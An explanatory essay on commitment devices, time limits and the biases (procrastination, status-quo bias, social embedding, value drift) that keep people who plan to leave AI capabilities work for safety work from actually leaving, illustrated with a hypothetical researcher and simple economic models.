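# Commitment devices and tripwires for leaving AI capabilities work

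## The plan to do capabilities work first and safety work later

Some people who believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe take jobs that make AI more powerful. Some of them plan to stay only a few years, long enough to learn how the best systems work and earn a reputation, and then switch to work that makes AI less dangerous. A commitment device is an arrangement they make in advance so that they actually switch. It can be as simple as writing down a departure date and showing it to a friend, or as strict as an agreement to forfeit money if they stay.

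### Capabilities work and safety work

Capabilities work is research or engineering whose main effect is to make AI systems more powerful, such as training larger models or finding cheaper ways to train them. Safety work aims mainly to reduce the risk of serious harm from AI systems. It includes testing models for dangerous abilities, studying how they work internally, and protecting them from theft. Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models of their time, do both kinds of work. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

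People in the field disagree about where capabilities work ends and safety work begins. This is partly because capabilities work is defined by its effect and safety work by its aim, so a single project can be both. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. It helps developers control their models, and most researchers count it as a safety technique. It also made the models more useful, and the careers charity 80,000 Hours argues in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) that it may well have sped up the whole field.

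A researcher cannot prove that a project counts as safety work by pointing to a benchmark score. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared models' results on safety benchmarks (standard tests with a score) with their general ability, and found that the two were closely linked for around half of the benchmarks. This was true of tests of truthfulness but mostly not of tests of bias. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found that for AI agents, the link between safety scores and general knowledge depends on the metric used. Two of the safety scores it audited seemed to trade off against each other across seven models (a rank correlation of −0.64), but were unrelated across eighteen (+0.02). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that those with the same safety label often rank models differently, whereas those with the same capability label rank them in much the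 same order. This doesn't necessarily mean the safety tests are badly made, since safety may be several different things.

Some jobs are still easy to classify. 80,000 Hours thinks that building larger models with more computing power and data does the most to speed up the arrival of very powerful AI, and that building applications on finished models does less. Other jobs are harder to classify, which makes a promise to switch to safety work easier to evade. Someone who has promised to be doing safety work by 2030 can technically keep that promise by relabeling a project as safety work.

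### The career-capital argument

Career capital is the stock of skills, contacts, credentials and savings that makes a person's later work more effective. As an example of the argument from career capital, suppose a researcher called Ruth is finishing a doctorate in machine learning at the end of 2026. A frontier AI company has offered her a place on a team that makes large training runs cheaper, which is clearly capabilities work. She worries about AI risk and plans to take the job, stay for three years, and then join a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities.

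Her first reason is that these companies build the best models, so she would learn firsthand how the models work and fail, and who decides what. 80,000 Hours rates the career capital from these jobs as among the best that many people can get for safety work. It adds that for someone junior, career capital can matter more than the job's direct effect.

Another claim is that she would do little harm because she is one person among many. Expert 8 makes this argument most precisely in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, a collection of expert opinions on whether people worried about AI should take capabilities roles. Expert 8 notes that around 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021. One more researcher would add 1/6,000 to that number, in a field that already has billions of dollars in funding. Expert 8 thinks the good that a well-placed, safety-minded person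 can do later is likely to be much larger than this harm.

That fraction gives every researcher equal weight, and it is based on the number of people at an academic conference, whereas Ruth would be joining one of the few teams that train the largest models. Expert 9 in the same collection argues instead that AI talent is so concentrated that top researchers and engineers single-handedly account for large amounts of progress. 80,000 Hours also gives little weight to the argument that somebody else would do the job anyway. A company that picks Ruth presumably expects her to do it better than the next candidate, and high salaries and fast hiring suggest that talent is scarce. If Ruth is unusually able, her later safety work would be worth more, but her three years of capabilities work would also speed up AI progress more.

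Time is the other difficulty. In May 2026 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, said in *Your Biggest Lever*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that career capital now matters somewhat less than it did, because the most important years may be close. He still thinks it is worth having, since a year spent becoming 20% more productive is made up within four or five. Ruth would spend three years in her capabilities job. If the useful period is ten years, she would have seven left and would need to be 43% more productive in them to match someone who started safety work at once, not counting the harm from her capabilities work. If the useful period is five years, she would have two left and would need to be two and a half times as productive. Todd also told the podcast host Qureshi (2026) that Jack Clark of Anthropic estimates a 60% chance that AI research is automated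 by the end of 2028, when Ruth would still have a year left in the job.

Even if the argument survives all this, it still has a weak step. Ruth takes the job today, but her future self has to leave it. All the good in the plan comes from its second half, which she cannot carry out now.

A little arithmetic shows how much hangs on this. Let *p* be the chance that she really moves, *G* the good her later safety work would do, *h* the harm from the three planned years, and *H* the harm from a whole career of capabilities work if she never moves. The plan beats a harmless job elsewhere only if

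*p*(*G* − *h*) − (1 − *p*)*H* > 0, which is the same as *p* > *H* / (*G* − *h* + *H*).

With invented figures of one unit of harm a year over a possible ten-year career, *h* = 3 and *H* = 10, and the later good is *G* = 15. Ruth then needs a better than 45% chance of leaving. If she could instead go straight into safety work worth 8 units, she needs a better than 82% chance. The second comparison is often the right one because, according to 80,000 Hours, government institutes, nonprofits and universities now offer many more ways into the field than they used to.

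People tend to overrate their own *p*. *Commitment Contracts* (Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, 2009) cites a study that followed 3,000 people who had made New Year's resolutions, of whom 52% were confident of success and 12% succeeded. Ruth may have better odds because she has thought harder about her plan than most people think about a resolution, and leaving a job is a single act, with no daily temptation to relapse. But she also earns a large salary by staying, an incentive that someone trying to quit smoking doesn't face.

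### What 80,000 Hours and its experts advise

80,000 Hours says of working at a frontier AI company that "it's complicated". It favours roles aimed directly at reducing risk. It advises people to avoid most others, including research and engineering to make models more powerful, unless they trust the company's leadership enough to feel "awesome" about helping the company succeed. Ruth's offer is clearly for one of the roles to avoid. The charity is also wary of her argument because people can use similar reasoning to excuse unethical conduct, though it does not say the argument is never right.

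The advice has become stricter over time. In the original version of June 2023, 80,000 Hours thought that many capabilities roles, especially junior ones, would not be harmful and might even be beneficial, though it already thought that advancing capabilities was probably harmful in general. A major revision in August 2024 added an account of the troubles at OpenAI, where several senior safety staff had resigned that spring. The version online in September 2026 listed no major update since then, so the fullest advice on the question predates two years of rapid change in the industry.

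For people who accept such a job, the charity's main advice is to stay close to others who work on reducing catastrophic risks. It warns against talking only to people whose income depends on the company's success. It also tells readers to "be ready to quit", which means keeping some savings, maintaining intellectual influences outside the company, and repeatedly asking themselves whether they could still make the switch. In the 2023 version, the charity recommended saving at least six to twelve months of living costs.

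Todd's advice in 2026 comes closer to a commitment device. He told The Cognitive Revolution that people should be suspicious when they conclude that the most useful job in the world is at a famous, fast-growing, high-paying company. He advised them to cultivate a few friends who will call them out, and suggested they also write down a commitment to those friends, such as "if this happens, I will do that". Standards slip gradually, and a written commitment makes this easier to notice.

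The worry behind this advice is clearest in the earlier collection of expert answers. 80,000 Hours wrote to the 22 people it thought best informed, choosing them partly for their range of views, and 11 replied, all anonymously. Their answers are opinions and cannot show how often anything happens, but they come from people who have thought about the question. Several of them flatly disagree with each other. For instance, Expert 5 regards publishing capabilities advances as unacceptable, while Expert 10 thinks people concerned about AI worry too much about the harm one engineer can do.

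Expert 1 mostly favors Ruth's plan, expecting the gain in skills to outweigh the harm for people early in their careers. But Expert 1 also describes how the plan fails: the role is comfortable, the promotions keep coming, and the person ends up "never quite getting around to working on the most core safety stuff". Expert 1 adds that people at these companies tend to hold, or come to hold, the view that making AI safe will be fairly easy, and attributes much of this to motivated reasoning and conformity. However, the companies may simply attract people who are already optimistic.

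Expert 4 fears a different failure, value drift, which is a change in aims or beliefs that the person's earlier self would not have endorsed and that does not come from learning something. This expert would not be surprised to hear of someone who joined OpenAI or DeepMind to build skills, made friends among the researchers, and ended up calling the risk overblown "without ever encountering an argument for that conclusion that they would endorse". With no other information, Expert 4 would favour taking a capabilities role to build skills if the person keeps friends who worry about AI risk and continues to read about it, and would oppose it otherwise.

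Inertia and drift call for different remedies. If Ruth in 2030 still wants to leave but hasn't got round to it, a deadline or a nagging friend may be enough. If she no longer sees why she should leave, reminding her of her old plan won't be enough, because she will think the plan was a mistake.

Some people do move from frontier companies into safety work. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, a 2026 page that tells company staff their influence "may disappear soon", gives two examples from OpenAI. Jade Leung, who led its governance work, became chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute. Daniel Kokotajlo, a policy researcher, founded the AI Futures Project, which published a widely read forecast of AI development. Neither person's job title at OpenAI suggests capabilities work, so these examples don't show that people in capabilities roles like Ruth's make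 the same move.

### Commitment devices, hard and soft

Economists have studied this kind of problem for decades, mostly in people who want to save more or smoke less. Bryan, Karlan and Nelson review the evidence in *Commitment Devices* (2010) and define a commitment device as an arrangement that a person enters into to make it easier to carry out their own future plans. Their 2009 working version adds two conditions. The danger to the plan must come from the person's own later choices, and the arrangement must not be a strategic move in dealings with somebody else. Ruth would be using a commitment device if she handed a friend $20,000 to give away should she still be in the job in 2030. Threatening to resign unless her company delays a release would not qualify, because she would be bargaining with the company.

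A hard commitment carries a material penalty or removes an option, while a soft one has only psychological or social consequences. In an example from Bryan and colleagues, a saver with a hard commitment account forfeits interest after missing a monthly payment, while the soft version is an ordinary separate account labeled "Hawaiian Vacation". Real arrangements can fall anywhere between these extremes. Soft commitments seem to be more common, although economists have said less about why they work.

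The mechanics of a hard commitment are clearest in the same authors' story of a runner, Rachel, who agrees to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks during a ten-mile training run. Out on the road, walking looks better to her than running. The contract holds if $1,000 is more than the gap between what running now seems to cost her and what it seems to be worth. If the gap is wider, she walks and loses the money as well, and would have done better never to sign. For Ruth the gap includes a frontier company's salary, so a stake that would keep Rachel running might not move her at all. (Whether she is wise to bind a later self who will know more than she does now is a separate question.)

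There seems to be no controlled study of such devices among AI researchers. Five kinds are open to Ruth, and she could combine them:

- **A time limit** is a date, fixed in advance, by which she will have left capabilities work; hers is 31 December 2029.
- **An exit condition**, or tripwire, is an event that obliges her to leave or formally reconsider, for example her company releasing a model that has failed its own safety tests.
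- **A public pledge** is a promise to an audience under her own name, and she can make it conditional on enough colleagues promising the same, as *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposed in May 2026.
- **Advisers** are people outside the company, in her case two friends in safety research, who question her every six months about whether she should still be there.
- **Money at stake** is a sum she loses by staying, such as the $20,000 in her friend's hands, and it is the only one of the five that is hard by its nature.

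## Why people who mean to leave stay

Suppose it is July 2030 and Ruth is still making training runs cheaper, six months after the date she set for leaving. She may have meant to resign every month and put it off each time. She may never have reconsidered whether to leave, because staying required no decision. Most of her friends, and the people whose good opinion she values, may now work at the company. Or she may now think AI is less dangerous than she used to believe, and so no longer want to leave.

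Procrastination, status-quo bias, social embedding and changed beliefs can all keep people from leaving. They often act together, but a device that works against one may do nothing about another, as with inertia and drift.

### Procrastination

Economists often explain procrastination by present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate costs and benefits. In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), O'Donoghue and Rabin illustrate it with a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. They suggest that virtually everyone would choose the seven hours if asked in February, but that when 1 April comes, most people would put the work off, even though waiting adds an hour.

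In their model, a person multiplies the value of everything in the future by a number β (beta) between 0 and 1. Someone with β = 1 has no present bias. With β = 0.7, a task with 10 units of unpleasantness feels like 10 if she must do it today and like 7 if she can do it later, whether next month or next year.

O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in *Choice and Procrastination*, apply this to tasks that cost something once and then bring a benefit in every later period. Leaving a job is roughly such a task. Ruth would pay a one-off cost *c*: the job search, an awkward talk with her manager, and some months of being the least experienced person in a new office. Each month after that would bring a benefit *b*, the value she puts on doing work she believes in. If she waits until next month, the cost shrinks in her eyes from *c* to β*c*, and she gives up one month's benefit, worth β*b* to her today.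 Leaving aside ordinary discounting of the future, someone who expects to leave next month therefore delays whenever

(1 − β)*c* > β*b*.

If *c* = 10, *b* = 2 and β = 0.7, the left side is 3 and the right side is 1.4, so Ruth delays. The numbers are the same every month, so she never leaves, although each month she sincerely expects to leave the next. After a year she has lost 24 units of benefit to put off a cost of 10, which she still faces.

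This Ruth is naive, in the economists' sense that she doesn't foresee her own future delays. A sophisticated Ruth has the same bias but knows about it. She still gains 3 units by postponing the cost, but she counts a loss of 1.4 for every month she would actually delay. She will accept a delay of two months, which loses her 2.8, but not three, which loses her 4.2. She will therefore leave in the first, second or third month, depending on when she expects her later self to act.

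Most people presumably know they have a present bias but underestimate how strong it will be. Suppose Ruth thinks that from next month her β will be 0.75. A person with that β would tolerate only one month of delay, so Ruth expects to leave within two months even if she does nothing today. She can accept a two-month delay, so she waits, and next month she reasons the same way.

| What Ruth believes her future β will be | When she expects to go if she doesn't go now | What she does |
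|---|---|---|
| 1 (naive) | Next month | Never leaves |
| 0.75 (partly naive) | Within two months | Never leaves |
| 0.7 (sophisticated) | Within three months | Leaves in month one, two or three |

So a small error about herself is enough to keep her there for good. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove more generally that, however slight a person's naivety, there is some task she will put off forever. They don't think real people delay forever, since outside deadlines intervene and some people eventually notice the pattern. But they suspect that people learn this slowly and don't carry the lesson over well from one situation to another.

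A penalty could break the cycle, and in this example it needn't be large. If Ruth owes a fine on a certain day unless she has left, and still expects to leave next month otherwise, any fine above 1.6 units (3 minus 1.4) will get her to go. That is less than the benefit of a single month. But it would be hard to get her to agree to the fine. O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that in the 1999 model, commitment devices never change what naive people do, because naive people are sure they will behave well and see no reason to restrict their choices.

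Waiting can also make the step harder. In another of their examples, a person with β = 0.5 must miss one of the next four Saturday films to write a report. The films improve each week and are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to her. If she is naive, she sees the first three and has to miss the best one. If she is sophisticated, she writes the report in the second week because she can tell she would otherwise miss the last film. Leaving will probably get harder for Ruth too, as her salary and friendships grow. But she has no deadline like the fourth Saturday, when the report has to be written.

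A better alternative can also make Ruth less likely to leave. Suppose her planned move to the testing nonprofit has a cost of 4 and a benefit of 2 a month. Then (1 − β)*c* is 1.2, less than the discounted monthly benefit of 1.4, so she goes at once. Now suppose a friend suggests starting her own research group, at a cost of 10 and a benefit of 2.5 a month. This is the better option over several years, so she plans to do it instead. But (1 − β)*c* is now 3, more than the discounted monthly benefit of 1.75, so she puts it off each month. She doesn't take the testing job either, because she expects to start the group soon.

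O'Donoghue and Rabin think an employee might start saving for retirement at once if there were a single fund, but never get round to choosing among many. They also conclude that people may procrastinate more over important goals than trivial ones, because important goals encourage ambitious plans. People trying to prevent a catastrophe may therefore be especially prone to delay. This suggests that Ruth should name a particular job she could realistically start in January 2030, even if she hopes to find something better.

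The evidence doesn't clearly support the model's central contrast. In *Sophisticated and naïve procrastination*, Cerrone and Lades (2017) sorted participants by whether they were aware of their present bias, then gave them an experimental task to do on one of three dates. The sophisticated participants did it significantly later than the naive ones, whereas the model predicts they would do it earlier. A short experimental task is very different from a resignation, and the sorting relied on a new measure. Still, knowing about her bias may not protect Ruth from it.

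The model also fits one-time costs of leaving, such as a job search, better than lasting ones. A pay cut lasts as long as the new job does, so it belongs in *b*, and if Ruth minds it enough, *b* may be zero or negative. She would then be staying because she prefers to, and more patience would not change that. Anything that makes her present job feel more worthwhile also lowers *b*. Expert 1 in the 80,000 Hours collection expects that people in capabilities roles can fairly often shift their work toward safety projects. This is probably good in itself, but if Ruth spent every Friday on safety, she would have less reason to leave.

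Someone with short timelines (the expectation that very powerful AI will arrive soon) can delay leaving until it makes sense to stay. With the original numbers, leaving is worth the trouble to Ruth only if she has at least eight months of useful work ahead of her, since eight months at 1.4 come to 11.2 and seven come to 9.8. If she believes the important period ends in 2031, she can put off leaving until fewer than eight months remain and it is no longer worth the trouble.

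### Status-quo bias

Ruth could also stay without putting anything off, because this is the job she already has. Status-quo bias is the tendency to keep a current arrangement even when one would choose an alternative if choosing afresh. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) tested for it with a questionnaire that 486 students, mostly first-year MBA students, filled in during class. The choices were hypothetical and nobody was paid.

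In one question, students chose among jobs at several colleges. Some read that they had just finished a graduate degree and that all the jobs were new offers. Others read that they already taught at one of the colleges and that the others had approached them. When both jobs were new offers, 26% of students (8 of 31) chose a certain West Coast college over an East Coast one. When the West Coast college was their current employer, 79% (30 of 38) chose to stay.

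That is the study's most striking result, and it isn't typical. When the choice was between another West Coast college and one in the Midwest, 23% chose the Midwestern college when it was a new offer and 32% when it was the current job, a difference that could easily be chance. Across all the questions, Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimate that an option half of people would choose on a fresh look is chosen by about 59% when it is the status quo. The bias was weaker when people had a strong preference and, in relative terms, stronger when they had more options. If Ruth still feels strongly about leaving in 2030, this bias alone probably won't stop her. It matters more if the two jobs look about equally good to her by then.

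The finding has mostly held up. In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the questions with two groups of American online workers, 311 and 316 people, after publishing their analysis plan. They judged the original study too small to give precise estimates. They again found the bias in the question about college jobs, as well as in questions about investments and a safety budget, but found little or none in a question about the color of a car. One possible reason is that changing the color is no trouble, whereas people may have imagined having to move house and make new friends when they thought about changing colleges. If so, part of the apparent bias in the job question is a sensible response to real difficulties.

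Samuelson and Zeckhauser also looked at decisions with real money at stake. Only about 3% of Harvard's employees switched health plans in a typical year. To test whether this was because they were happy with their plans, the researchers compared them with new employees, who had no existing plan to keep. Among people who enrolled in 1986, 9.8% chose the university's old standard plan, while 31% of everyone else was still in it. The gap persisted within age groups. Switching would have had to be about ten times as common for the two groups' choices to be similar. Some longer-serving employees no doubt wanted to keep a doctor they knew, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

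The comparison suggests that Ruth could test herself by asking whether she would accept her present job if it were offered to her today. She may find it hard to answer honestly. After the experiments, most students readily accepted that people in general had the bias but were slightly skeptical that they had it themselves. Samuelson and Zeckhauser expected the bias to be stronger outside the classroom, partly because their questionnaire always set out the alternatives. Ruth isn't routinely shown safety jobs alongside her own, so she may not notice that she has a decision to make.

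She may also stay because she chose the job herself. In a classroom exercise that Samuelson and Zeckhauser describe, over 90% of students decided to launch a promising product. They then learned that its first year had gone badly, and about 60% of them chose to keep investing. Other students got the same bad news but read that different managers had made the original decision, and only about 35% of them kept investing. The exercise was informal, but it fits the common observation that people find it harder to give up on their own projects than on someone else's.

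In the best-known experiment on real decisions to change course, the economist Steven Levitt invited people who couldn't make up their minds to toss a virtual coin on his website, according to *To Change, or Not to Change* (2016), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Their questions ranged from whether to divorce to whether to change their hair color. They didn't have to follow the result, but *Heads or Tails* (Levitt 2021) reports that for important decisions, such as quitting a job, people whose toss came up for change were more likely to make the change than people whose toss came up for carrying on. Six months later, they were also happier and more satisfied with their decision.

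Someone truly torn between two options should, on average, do about equally well with either. If those who change do better, undecided people may be giving too much weight to staying put. Levitt's rule of thumb, quoted in the press release *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020), is to "choose the action that represents a change" when undecided.

The coin assigned people to the two groups at random, which is the study's great strength. But the participants had come to a website because they were stuck and were willing to let a coin influence a major decision, so they may have had more to gain from a change than others in similar jobs. The study also relied on what participants reported later, so it would overstate the benefits of change if people whose change had gone well were more likely to respond. It offers Ruth some reassurance if she is wavering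 in 2030. If she is contented or has stopped thinking about the question, she will be unlike the participants, who were looking for help with a decision. The study also measured happiness, which is only a small part of why she wants to leave.

### Social embedding

Someone who wants to leave and has stopped procrastinating may still have a lot to lose. Psychologists who study why people quit their jobs once concentrated on job satisfaction and what other jobs people could get. *Why people stay* (Mitchell, Holtom and colleagues, 2001) proposed adding job embeddedness, which has three parts. Links are a person's ties to other people, teams and groups. Fit is how well the job and the community suit them, and sacrifice is what they say they would give up by leaving.

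All three would apply to Ruth. After three years she has a mentor, a team and perhaps housemates at the company. She is good at using internal tools that exist nowhere else. She would lose a high salary, early access to the best models and probably some unvested shares if she left.

QIC-WD's *Job Embeddedness*, a summary from an American workforce research center, explains that the parts of embeddedness can also lie outside work. People give up more when a new job means moving to another city. In this respect, Ruth's move may be easier than most if the nonprofit is across town and she can keep her flat and her running club. Staying in the city will help less if most of the friends she sees outside work are colleagues.

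Embeddedness seems to predict who leaves. Mitchell and colleagues developed their measure with two samples of employees and found that it helped explain both intentions to leave and actual departures, even after controlling for job satisfaction, commitment to the organization, job alternatives and job search. Someone with more ties may therefore stay when an equally unhappy colleague with an equally good offer leaves.

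People who expect to stay have more reason to make friends at work and settle nearby, so this doesn't prove that the ties keep people in place. The people studied also weren't AI researchers. Pay at frontier companies is unusually high, so leaving should mean a larger sacrifice. But researchers with scarce skills can find another job more easily than most people, and may be able to return if the move goes badly.

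Ruth took the job to gain contacts, standing and skills, and these are now much of what keeps her there. She could take some of them with her. A good understanding of how large models fail would be useful at the nonprofit, and a former colleague can still answer her emails. She would lose other advantages by leaving, particularly if she has been promoted. In the 80,000 Hours collection, Expert 1 warns that some senior roles, such as raising money for an AI company or promoting its results, teach little that carries over to work purely on safety. The longer Ruth stays, the larger the share of her gains that may not carry over.

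A particular event often prompts people to finally leave. Researchers call this a shock, and *Should I stay or should I go* (University of Washington, 2007) gives a fight with one's boss and an unexpected job offer as examples. A shock forces people to compare staying with leaving, which they might not otherwise do. Holtom and Inderrieden cite a study across several industries in which a shock, rather than a build-up of dissatisfaction, immediately preceded more than 60% of voluntary departures.

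That figure covers only people who left. The number who had a similar shock and stayed would be more useful, and people may remember a dramatic reason better than a gradual one. But the finding fits well with status-quo bias. If people rarely reconsider their jobs unprompted, Ruth may need to arrange a prompt in advance, which is what exit conditions are meant to do. Even a reliable prompt would leave her ties intact, so she would also need somewhere to go and people she would know there.

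### Changed beliefs

So far Ruth has wanted to leave, or would want to if she thought about it properly. She may also stop wanting to leave because of the conformity and motivated reasoning that Expert 1 describes. She will hear her colleagues' best arguments over lunch, but the best replies are in papers that she may keep putting off reading.

Some of what a safety researcher's colleagues at an AI company tell her will be right. They know the models better than most of the company's critics do, and she should learn something from them in three years. But this learning is hard to distinguish from value drift, especially for the researcher herself. Expert 1 would most like to see safety researchers spend part of their careers inside AI companies and part outside. That seems sensible, but it assumes they will manage to leave.

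Changing her mind about what counts as safety work would be enough to keep Ruth from leaving, even if her view of the risk stayed the same. In the 80,000 Hours collection, Expert 8 points out that safety research has repeatedly expanded to include topics once thought too remote from the worst risks, and expects this to continue. Skills that now look like capabilities skills, such as making models learn continuously or work reliably in unfamiliar situations, may turn out to be important for safety. This view is reasonable and may well be correct, but it would also let almost anyone at a frontier company relabel their work as safety without feeling dishonest.

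Expert 6 is just as doubtful about the label "capabilities" but offers a criterion that Ruth would find harder to reinterpret. This expert is most wary of work that removes obstacles to very powerful AI. The biggest category on the list is making the training of large models more efficient, which is Ruth's job. Expert 6 advises avoiding such work, even when it is good for one's career, unless it has a clear benefit for safety or careful safeguards against harm. Ruth could copy that advice into her plan before she starts. She might disagree with it in 2030, but she could hardly claim that it didn't apply to her.

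A fine might still make someone leave after she has changed her mind, but friends who worry about AI risk are more likely to persuade her because they can argue with her.

### People who have moved

Beliefs can also change in the other direction. Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal, shared the 2018 Turing Award for helping to develop deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems. He did not work on catastrophic risk for most of his career, but in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, he said publicly that he had changed his mind about how soon such risks might arise, and he turned his research toward safety. He went on to chair the International AI Safety Report, a government-commissioned review of the evidence, and in 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build safer kinds of AI.

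Bengio is probably the most prominent person to have moved from advancing AI to making it safer, but he had no plan like Ruth's to switch after a certain number of years. He switched because he had become worried, so he didn't need a device to remind him of an earlier intention. He was also a professor with an established reputation, and could change his subject without giving up a frontier company's salary and shares.

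John Schulman's moves are harder to interpret. He co-founded OpenAI and helped create ChatGPT. In August 2024 he left for Anthropic, saying he wanted to focus more on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and return to hands-on technical work. He left Anthropic about six months later and soon became chief scientist of Thinking Machines Lab, a new company that develops AI models.

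Alignment was already part of his work at OpenAI, and a company that builds models can do alignment research too, so his changes of employer don't establish that he turned to safety and then drifted back. Nor do they show how he divided his time or what he thought about the risks. But they do show that someone who leaves a job to concentrate on safety may have moved again a year later. If Ruth's plan only requires her to leave by the end of 2029, she could follow it and be back in capabilities work by the following summer.

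Nobody seems to have published a count of people who have moved from capabilities work to safety work. Even with that count, Ruth would still need to know how many people joined frontier companies intending to move, and what share of them had done so after three or five years. To find out, researchers would have to record people's intentions when they joined and then follow everyone, including those who no longer wanted to talk about it. Without such a study, she will mostly hear about people whose departures made the news, because someone who meant to leave in 2027 and is still there doesn't usually announce it.

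## Time limits: leaving by a fixed date

Ruth's time limit is 31 December 2029, three years after she starts. A date is attractive because she needs almost no judgment to apply it. She won't have to decide whether AI has become more dangerous or whether she still trusts her company. 80,000 Hours lists stress among the drawbacks of frontier company jobs, partly because people in them need to keep assessing whether their role is harmful. Someone who has already set a date can perhaps make that assessment less often.

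Even so, it is hard to find anyone who has publicly proposed a specific time limit for jobs at AI companies. 80,000 Hours advises people to be ready to quit, and Expert 1 in its collection suggests splitting a career between AI companies and other places. Neither gives a date, so Ruth has to work it out herself.

### Choosing the date

Ruth should leave once the losses from another six months in the job would outweigh the gains. The gains are whatever she would learn that is useful in safety work, so skill with the company's internal tools doesn't count. The losses are the six months of safety work she wouldn't do and the harm from six more months of capabilities work.

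Suppose her first six months make her 15% more productive in later safety work, and each further six months adds less: 12 percentage points, then 9, 7, 5 and 4. These figures are invented, but they shrink because people usually learn fastest at the start of a job. The table gives the total safety work she would do, measured in years at her present productivity. It assumes the useful period lasts either ten or five years from the day she starts, and it leaves out the harm.

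| Time in the capabilities job | Productivity afterwards | Total over ten years | Total over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| 6 months | 115% | 10.9 | 5.2 |
| 1 year | 127% | 11.4 | 5.1 |
| 18 months | 136% | 11.6 | 4.8 |
| 2 years | 143% | 11.4 | 4.3 |
| 3 years | 152% | 10.6 | 3.0 |

With a ten-year period, her best time to leave is after 18 months. Staying another six months would raise her productivity by 7 points over the remaining eight years, a gain of 0.56 years of work, but she would lose half a year at her current productivity, or 0.68 years of work. With a five-year period, her best time to leave is after six months, and if she stays three years, she does about two-fifths less than if she had started safety work at once. If she thinks the two periods are equally likely, she should stay about a year.

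Counting the harm from capabilities work makes the best leaving date earlier still. If each year of that work undoes half a year of safety work, the best stay falls to one year in the ten-year case, and in the five-year case Ruth shouldn't take the job at all. Even ignoring the harm, a six-month stay is worthwhile only if the useful period lasts nearly four years. Jack Clark reportedly thinks AI research will more likely than not be automated by the end of 2028. If that happens and ends the useful period, she would have had only two years.

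The table treats every year of safety work as equally valuable, which may be wrong. Expert 3 in the 80,000 Hours collection argues that some safety problems need many years of work in sequence, so people who start late can't catch up by working faster. But this expert accepts that other safety work will become much easier once very powerful systems exist. Ruth wants to test models for dangerous abilities, and she can't test models that nobody has built yet, so she has less reason than a theorist to worry about the early years.

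She should do this calculation before she starts. If she waits until 2029, she will be estimating how much she still has to learn from a job she may not want to leave, and there will always be more to learn. She should also decide what counts as leaving and how long she has to stay away, so that she can't meet the date by relabeling her project or taking a short break.

### When a date makes a difference

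On 31 December 2029, Ruth can ignore her date and leave in January instead. In the present-bias model, with the same values as before (cost of leaving *c* = 10, monthly benefit *b* = 2, β = 0.7), she still expects to leave next month, so missing the date doesn't seem to matter to her. If she is sophisticated, she would leave within three months even without a date, so a date could speed this up by two months at most.

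A leaving date with no penalty attached can still work for someone who hates breaking her word. Guilt or embarrassment could get her to leave, just as a small fine would have.

A real last chance changes the calculation much more. Suppose the testing nonprofit has a job for her that will lapse if she doesn't start on 2 January, and she believes she will never get another. She is now choosing between leaving at once and never leaving. If *N* is the number of months for which she would enjoy the benefit, she goes if

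β*bN* > *c*.

With the same values, 1.4*N* must be more than 10, so *N* must be more than about 7. If she has five useful years ahead of her (*N* = 60), the left side is 84, and she would leave even if the loss from leaving were eight times as large.

Few job offers are a last chance for someone with Ruth's skills, but she would also leave to avoid a smaller setback. If losing this offer meant waiting *m* months before she could start another job, she would leave as long as β*bm* > (1 − β)*c*. With her numbers, this is 1.4*m* > 3, so a delay of three months is long enough. But she has to believe she would face that delay, and if she thinks she could find an equally good job by February, she will let the offer lapse.

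Accepting a job early also helps because, in June 2029, the burden and all the benefits of moving in January are still in the future. Present bias shrinks both equally, so it gives her no reason to put off saying yes. By January, she will also have finished the job search, and if the remaining burden of the move is less than about 4.7 units, she will leave without any deadline. But searching for a job is unpleasant too, so she may put that off, and the date by which she sends her applications may matter more than the date on which she leaves.

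### Experiments with deadlines

For more than twenty years, the best-known evidence that deadlines overcome procrastination came from Ariely and Wertenbroch's *Procrastination, deadlines, and performance* (2002). It reported that many people willingly set themselves deadlines, which helped somewhat, but that evenly spaced deadlines set by somebody else helped more. In one experiment, 60 people had three weeks to proofread three texts. Those with weekly deadlines supposedly made 136 corrections on average, compared with 71 for those with only a final deadline.

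The journal retracted the paper on 2 September 2026. Two days earlier, Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson had published *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* (2026), an analysis of the original data files. Of the 20 people in the final-deadline group, 18 had made the same number of corrections on each of the three texts as another participant. In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)* they examined the paper's other main experiment, in which students on an executive course wrote three short papers. They concluded that someone had altered the final grades of 13 students, 12 of them in the direction of the paper's hypothesis.

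Ariely's co-author, Wertenbroch, says he never had the data and accepts that much or all of it is false. Ariely agrees that the data can't be trusted but says he isn't sure how this happened, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* (2026). He advised people who had built their lives around committing to deadlines to "believe it less".

Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance"*, repeated the proofreading experiment with 124 people and found that the type of deadline made no detectable difference to how many errors people found, how late they were or how much they earned. Participants earned 20 cents for each error they found and lost $2 for each day they were late. The researchers randomly gave them weekly deadlines, a choice of their own deadlines, or only a final one. About nine in ten of those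 who could set their own binding deadlines did so, even though this exposed them to penalties. Many people never finished, and even the group with weekly deadlines, which submitted the most, handed in only 52% of the texts. A nearly identical run with 120 people a year earlier had given much the same results.

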